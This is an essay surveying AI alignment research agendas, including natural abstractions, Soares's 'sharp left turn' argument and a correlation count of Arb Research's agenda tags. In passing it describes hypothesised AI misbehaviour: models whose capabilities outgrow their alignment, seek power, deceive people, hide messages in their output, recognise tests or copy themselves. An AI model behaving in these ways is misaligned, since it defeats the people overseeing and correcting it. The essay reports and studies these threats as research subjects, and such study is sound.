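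*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) uses a gas in a box as an example. A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each one. But collisions magnify any error in that description. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an error in the twentieth decimal place would ruin a prediction of the molecules' motion after about 20 collisions, which takes a few billionths of a second. After that, the only useful facts are the number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, because it follows from the physics of the gas.

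Wentworth and David Lorell have a more general mathematical account, which they call natural latents. A natural latent is a piece of information that meets two conditions:

- Someone can recover it from many separate parts of a system.
- Once someone knows it, one part gives no further information about another.

The bias of a bent coin is a simple case. After 1,000 tosses, either half of the results is usually enough to estimate the bias to within about four percentage points. Once someone knows the bias exactly, the first 500 tosses do not help predict the rest.

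Wentworth plans to understand such concepts well enough to find them inside an AI, choose one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's internal search towards it. If this worked, it would avoid the worst form of ARC's ontology problem, in which people can't recognise anything in the AI's model of the world as a diamond.

The theory is far from doing this. Natural latents specify which information matters at a distance, but not how a mind will represent it or which laws connect the resulting concepts. Wentworth calls the question of how a network stores the structure of its environment "wide open", and he has been looking for the next theoretical step since 2025.

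Critics also doubt that the gas is a typical case. One commenter on *The Plan* pointed out that no one can intuitively explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. Chemists can get the number from a simulation, but the causes interact in ways too complicated to show in a diagram. People may favour simple summaries partly because human minds cannot track many causes at once, and an AI might not share that limit. Another commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work. Such concepts are among the most important for alignment, and the physics of gases gives no reason to expect an AI to form them.

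The program belongs only loosely in the foundational, average-case quadrant. It is foundational because Wentworth wants theorems that carry over to new kinds of AI, even though he studies trained networks for evidence. It is average-case because its hypothesis is about what minds tend to learn, so a single mind with alien concepts would not refute it. But Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* classes the program as worst-case, and Wentworth's aims partly support this. He has written that interpretability tools would need a guarantee that no dangerous reasoning happens outside the structures they identify.

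Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, expects a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. He wants to discover how human social instincts work so that developers can adapt some of them for AI. Arb Research also lists this work as worst-case, but people with ordinary social instincts sometimes do terrible things, so adapting those instincts would more plausibly produce an AI that is usually decent than one that always is.

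High-Actuation Spaces, a smaller program, does not fit neatly into one category. Its researchers worry that later AI will run on different hardware, such as brain-like chips, where today's tools for inspecting networks would not work. They want a hardware-independent way to infer a system's goals. Arb Research lists their target as the pessimistic case.

### Soares's case against prosaic plans

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in 2022 that nearly everyone working on alignment was avoiding its central difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but once they had built up knowledge through culture, they invented birth control.

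Soares applied this to several plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He had two objections to ELK. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human know-how comes from books and culture rather than genes, so developers might be unable to correct bad behaviour by further training. Second, the AI's concepts might change so fast that the reporter could no longer translate them. A reporter that kept up would have to be very capable, and developers would then have to keep it honest through the same transition.

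He thought it would be an enormous advance just to build an AI that reliably maximised the amount of diamond in the universe, whatever its abilities, and that nobody knew how to do it. Interpretability could help if it became good enough to understand and redirect an alien mind, but he saw few people aiming for that.

Soares thought that about three MIRI-supported approaches attacked part of the problem. Another, Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, might help if it succeeded far beyond what Soares expected, but he did not believe its hypothesis. He thought at least nine others, including ELK, assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He guessed that MIRI-style research would need a century at its past rate. MIRI had funded or offered to fund most of the work he favoured, which he said was no coincidence.

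Christiano replied in the comments that the argument was too vague to guide research. ARC already writes down ways in which abilities could generalise far beyond training, such as long chains of logical deduction or continued learning by trial and error, and checks whether a proposed method would keep up. He listed four sources of new ability that might escape gradient descent:

- The AI searches internally for good ideas or plans.
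- Patterns of thought compete inside the AI, and those that gain influence spread.
- The AI deliberately improves its own way of thinking.
- The AI builds new algorithms that bring their own alignment problems.

Christiano thought that some of these were real problems, but that none was obviously fatal. For example, an AI that was aligned up to that point would try to keep its new ways of thinking aligned, much as people would try to solve the problem for their descendants. He had no example of a method that survived the failures ARC could already describe and then failed only because of a sharp left turn.

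Wentworth objected that making the problem concrete may be the hard part. If so, a researcher who works only on difficulties that are already clear could miss the one that matters. He thought that when similar obstacles keep recurring, researchers should look for what they have in common and mostly ignore plans that do not address it. Christiano answered that he was asking only for examples, not a formal statement. A cryptographer who defends against one known attack has not made communication secure, but has learned more than someone who only insists that security is hard.

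Other researchers disputed how likely the scenario was. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that his plans did not address a sharp left turn, and said he was working on the futures he expected. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance and questioned his confidence. One of the people behind a proposal for truthful AI, which Soares had also criticised, said it was never meant to solve the central problem. Soares had written most of the opposing side of these exchanges, and warned readers that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans.

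Soares expects failure by default, whereas a breaker in ARC's game only has to describe a plausible way a method could fail. If he is right, prosaic plans fail even by an average-case standard. Even if Shah is right that a sharp left turn is unlikely, Christiano would have reason to prepare for one, but only once someone had described it in enough detail to test a method against. Soares does not expect much more warning before the turn than researchers had in 2022, so years of well-behaved models would do little to change his mind.

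## Are the two distinctions independent in practice?

The two distinctions are logically separate but related in practice. Researchers who do not assume that today's methods will continue are more likely to aim at the worst case than those who do, although most of the people who aim at the worst case work on today's networks. The link is moderate and based on only nine foundational programs.

### Ngo's grid

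Nobody has published work that sorts alignment research on exactly these two axes. The closest is a grid in Ngo's *Defining alignment research*. He wanted a definition that did not depend on guessing the research's effects, because the same work often makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, training on human feedback makes language models more obedient and also better at tasks. Methods for eliciting latent knowledge might also let developers extract what a network knows about protein folding.

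Ngo sorted research by the cases it targets and by its approach. Engineers try to make a system work. Behaviourist scientists study how training data determines what a model does, without looking inside it. Cognitivist scientists study the processing that produces the behaviour. He took the last two names from psychology, where behaviourists held that nobody could study mental states scientifically. Research on language and on animals in the wild later made that position hard to defend.

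| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling up models | Training on human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

He defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of this grid and capabilities research as work near the top left.

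The rows of Ngo's grid do not measure whether researchers assume that today's AI methods will continue. Eight of his nine examples concern the kind of AI that developers build now. The exception, agent foundations, is in the cognitivist row with two kinds of research on the insides of trained networks. A researcher can therefore work in that row and still assume that today's methods will continue, as ARC does.

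Kosoy accepted the general shape of the grid but proposed her own terms, "fragile" and "robust", for its columns. This was partly because rare failures can have systematic causes, so a low average rate need not mean that the remaining failures are bad luck. She also suggested a separate axis from vague to precise, and thought that robustness probably requires precision. She cited some of Christiano's work as research that tries to be robust without being very precise. She considered this a good way to start, provided the work becomes precise later.

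Her amendment makes the column easier to apply to a method, because one can ask whether the method's users could fix a failure and carry on. The amendment doesn't change the rows, so the grid still cannot show whether foundational research and worst-case research go together.

### Counting the programs

Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety makes a count possible. It covers about 70 research agendas, borrows Ngo's columns, and gives a "target case" and an estimate of full-time staff for most agendas. The current copy omits many of the target cases, but an earlier copy includes them.

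The review has 69 agendas if the several kinds of iterative alignment (the ordinary work of adjusting models until they behave better) count as one. Six of these have no target case, and another six have one that is mixed or variable. The other 57 each have a single target case, which is average-case for 20, pessimistic for 19 and worst-case for 18.

The placement test then separates the prosaic agendas from the foundational ones by asking whether each relies on current methods continuing. Nine of the 57 do not:

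- agent foundations
- tiling agents, which is research on AI that keeps its goals when it modifies itself or builds a successor
- behaviour alignment theory, which uses formal models to predict traits such as power-seeking
- natural abstractions
- Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda
- Byrnes's work on brain-like AI
- guaranteed-safe AI
- High-Actuation Spaces
- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a system that models the world without acting as an agent

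Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are borderline cases. Guaranteed-safe AI may use a language model to propose programs, although its safety does not depend on one. Scientist AI is a different way to build AI, but its developers might still use neural networks.

| | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic agendas | 20 | 17 | 11 | 48 |
| Foundational agendas | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
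| Staff on prosaic agendas | about 1,360 | about 435 | about 390 | about 2,185 |
| Staff on foundational agendas | 0 | about 11 | about 78 | about 89 |

Seven of the nine foundational agendas target the worst case, compared with 11 of the 48 prosaic ones (23%). Combining the average and pessimistic columns turns the top half of the table into a two-by-two count, with 37 and 11 prosaic agendas and 2 and 7 foundational ones. For a count like this, a correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means that one trait always accompanies the other. Here it is

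(37 × 7 − 11 × 2) / √(48 × 9 × 39 × 18) = 237/551 ≈ 0.43

The two distinctions are moderately correlated. If the 18 worst-case tags were assigned at random, the foundational agendas would receive seven or more about three times in a thousand. Treating both borderline agendas as prosaic leaves the correlation at 0.44. Excluding the 11 tagged agendas that only test models raises it to 0.51, because all 11 are prosaic and four have worst-case tags.

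The staff figures use the midpoint of each estimate, or the lower bound where the estimate has no upper limit. Arb Research estimated that 100–200 people work on reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, and more than 500 on iterative alignment, so reverse engineering counts as 150 and iterative alignment as 500. Weighted by staff, the correlation falls to 0.33. Foundational agendas have about 4% of the staff, and about five in six of the people on worst-case agendas work on prosaic ones. Reverse engineering alone has more staff than all the foundational agendas with an estimate combined.

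These totals are rough because Arb Research gives no estimate for four of the tagged agendas, including agent foundations and debate, and one person may count towards several agendas. But the prosaic worst-case agendas would still have the majority, with 217 people to 138, even if each had the fewest people in its range and each foundational agenda had the most.

### How far to trust the tags

Arb Research and Ngo use "worst-case" to mean somewhat different things. For Arb Research, an agenda's target case is the levels of alignment difficulty at which it would help. At the easy end, models reason honestly in writing, pretraining gives them decent values, and they find it hard to deceive people on the first attempt. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people without practice and hide messages in their output. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* calls the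 target-case tags a "best guess" at each agenda's "implied optimism".

A worst-case standard requires more than Arb Research's worst-case tag does. A test for deceptive behaviour fits the tag because it would be useful in Arb Research's worst case, but its builders would still consider it a success if it caught nine deceptive models out of ten. Similarly, Arb Research tags the agenda that includes singular learning theory as worst-case, although the agenda's researchers do not claim that their theory can guarantee safety.

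Some researchers also disagree with their tags. Alex Altair, whose program studies agent foundations, objected to the "worst-case" label in a comment on his entry in the *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024). He also wrote that the work is meant to clarify, rather than solve, most of the problems that alignment researchers list, so that others can avoid, postpone or solve them. A program with that aim may have no proposal that could pass or fail any standard.

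Ngo and Arb Research often place similar work in different columns. Ngo put training on human feedback in the pessimistic column, but Arb Research tags iterative alignment, which includes it, as average-case. Ngo put adversarial robustness under the worst case, while Arb Research tags red-teaming (attacking models to find their flaws) and safeguards against jailbreaks as average-case. They differ in the opposite direction on mechanistic interpretability, which Ngo called pessimistic, while Arb Research tags reverse engineering as worst-case. They agree on agent foundations and AI control. The categories do not match exactly, and Ngo called his own placements inherently subjective, but many of the tags could plausibly be off by one column.

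Arb Research said that its staff spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects, though they asked 50 researchers to check their own areas. One reader pointed out that the entry on their group listed three of its papers under titles that did not exist. The current copy lists real titles. The error shows that some mistakes got past the reviewers, though it does not mean the tags are wrong.

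Because there are only nine foundational agendas, reclassifying a few of them changes the correlation substantially. Moving agent foundations from worst-case to pessimistic, in line with Altair's objection, would reduce it from 0.43 to 0.35. Natural abstractions and brain-like AI also fit the average-case column better than their current tags, because both rely on what minds usually learn. Moving those two to average-case as well would reduce the correlation to 0.18.

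For a fair comparison, the prosaic tags need correcting too. If an agenda counts as worst-case only when one counterexample would defeat its proposal, most of the 11 prosaic worst-case agendas would lose the tag. ARC's heuristic explanations, debate and AI control have the strongest case for keeping it, and reverse engineering and causal abstractions (checking that a network carries out a specified algorithm) have a weaker one. That leaves three to five worst-case agendas among the 48 prosaic ones, and four or five among the nine foundational ones, depending on whether agent foundations keeps its tag. The correlation is then between 0.34 and 0.52, so the link remains under the stricter definition, though reasonable people could reach quite different figures.

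The 12 agendas without a single tag might weaken this pattern. Several of them, such as using game theory to predict how groups of AIs will behave, do not depend on any particular way of building AI. If they count as foundational and do not target the worst case, the foundational row would be less one-sided.

### Why foundational research might lean towards the worst case

An average requires a distribution. A team can estimate how often a language model fails by running it on prompts from its users and counting the failures. Nobody can do this for an AI that hasn't been designed yet, because its inputs, its structure and the range of training runs that might produce it are unknown. A theorist can still prove that every agent of a certain kind has some property. Such a result is worst-case because it covers the least favourable member of the class, whether or not the theorist is especially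 concerned about disasters. Kosoy's complaint that "average" does not specify a distribution matters more for undesigned AI than for a chatbot, whose users' prompts provide one.

If this explanation is right, foundational researchers who have something to observe should make more claims about typical cases. Wentworth, who can observe gases and the concepts inside trained networks, and Byrnes, who can study people, both do. Theorists of self-modifying agents have no comparable examples and rely on proofs. These are few cases, but they fit this explanation better than the idea that foundational researchers are simply more cautious.

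A second explanation is that researchers' beliefs about how hard alignment is influence both choices. Ngo observes that the harder people think alignment is, the more likely they are to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. That gives them reason both to look beyond today's methods and to distrust anything that only works on average. Some also worry that studying current systems makes them more capable. MIRI kept its research on agents secret partly for that reason. Kosoy compares the problem to assembling a dangerous machine, in which the parts that make it dangerous should go in last. She thinks the problem may now be too urgent for this advice to be followed.

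Pessimism would produce the correlation even if neither choice influenced the other. It could also inflate the count, because Arb Research's tags partly measure pessimism. Among the researchers whose views are best documented, Soares fits this explanation because he expects prosaic plans to fail by default and favours theories of agents. Christiano does not, because he demands worst-case safety for a cryptographer's reason, which gives him no motive to abandon today's methods.

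### Why prosaic research might lean towards the average

Developers can change a model, test it and see within days whether its average behaviour has improved. They also have commercial reasons to do so, and most of the industry funds iterative alignment. Ngo compares the situation to computer security. Any programmer could in principle write secure software, but it takes particular skills and rarely happens unless a team makes it a priority. He sees similar pressure on AI developers to give up worst-case performance for better average performance. Rare failures are also harder to study. About 62% of the prosaic staff in the count work on average-case agendas, more than a third of them on iterative alignment.

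Quick feedback can also attract people who began with a more demanding aim. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who use simple tools on specific safety problems, and test those tools on related tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. It estimates that 30–60 people work this way. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out this approach in an essay, which Arb Research lists among the critiques of reverse engineering.

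But present systems also make some worst-case research possible. Four of the prosaic worst-case agendas test whether models can tell that they are being tested, hide messages in their output, deceive people or copy themselves. Together they have about 125 staff, nearly a third of the prosaic worst-case total. Before models could do such things, researchers could only reason about them. Ngo considers it an open question whether methods for finding the worst behaviour of existing models will help with more capable ones, so this work may not cover the cases that worry Christiano. The availability of models to test explains why so much prosaic work is average-case, but it does not mean that prosaic researchers will avoid the worst case.

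The approach a researcher takes seems to matter as well. Of the 12 prosaic agendas that Arb Research classes purely as engineering, ten target the average case and none the worst. Of the 13 it classes purely as cognitive, which corresponds to Ngo's bottom row, two target the average case, seven the pessimistic case and four the worst case. So researchers who study what happens inside current networks target the average case almost as rarely as foundational researchers do. Much of the apparent difference between prosaic and foundational work is therefore a difference between adjusting behaviour and explaining it. Foundational researchers still target the worst case more often, in seven of nine agendas compared with four of these 13.

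### What hardness results do to the middle ground

A third explanation applies to researchers who want a guarantee for today's networks. A network's weights could be scrambled, which led ARC to want to watch training. This possibility probably rules out any fast method that works for every possible network. Researchers can then settle for a weaker claim, change what they analyse, or design a system whose safety does not depend on understanding the network.

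People have taken each of these routes. Arb Research describes a group of theorists, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, who suspect that formal verification is too hard. They try to prove instead that a training process would become safe if it had enough good data, time and network capacity. Arb Research tags their agenda as pessimistic, not worst-case. ARC kept its worst-case aim but changed what it plans to analyse. Guaranteed-safe AI moves the proof from the network to its output. Arb Research notes that this avoids the problem of eliciting latent knowledge but still requires solving the mismatch between human and machine concepts.

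These moves would push programs out of the prosaic worst-case cell and so strengthen the correlation. Few people in that cell work on guarantees, and Arb Research estimates that ARC's agenda has between one and ten people. But the hardness results cannot explain most of the foundational agendas. MIRI was working on theories of agents before large language models existed, so its researchers did not turn to theory after failing to verify one. The results also do not prove that the attempt is hopeless for researchers who care only about ordinarily trained networks.

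### Weighing the counterexamples

If Arb Research's tags are right, the prosaic worst-case cell is well populated, with 11 agendas and about 390 people. But most of those people work on reverse engineering or tests for dangerous behaviour, and few of them would abandon a method over one counterexample. Counting only those who would leaves perhaps a few dozen, including ARC's staff and researchers on debate. The foundational side is of similar size, with about 70 people excluding agent foundations. Roughly 55 of those work on guaranteed-safe AI, the least clearly foundational agenda in the group. By head count, then, the strict worst-case standard is not particular to either side.

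ARC is the most informative counterexample because it set out to combine the two positions. Its published theorems are average-case, as the hardness explanation would predict, but its researchers have kept the broader aim and have not moved to a different kind of AI. This is good evidence that someone can hold both positions for years, but weaker evidence that combining them works.

Almost no foundational agendas target the average case, and Arb Research's tags show none. By the stricter test, natural abstractions and Byrnes's work on brain-like AI qualify as average-case, with fewer than ten people between them at the midpoint estimates. That classification depends on a judgement about what counts as typical for minds that do not yet exist, and it would change if Wentworth or Byrnes decided to demand a guarantee.
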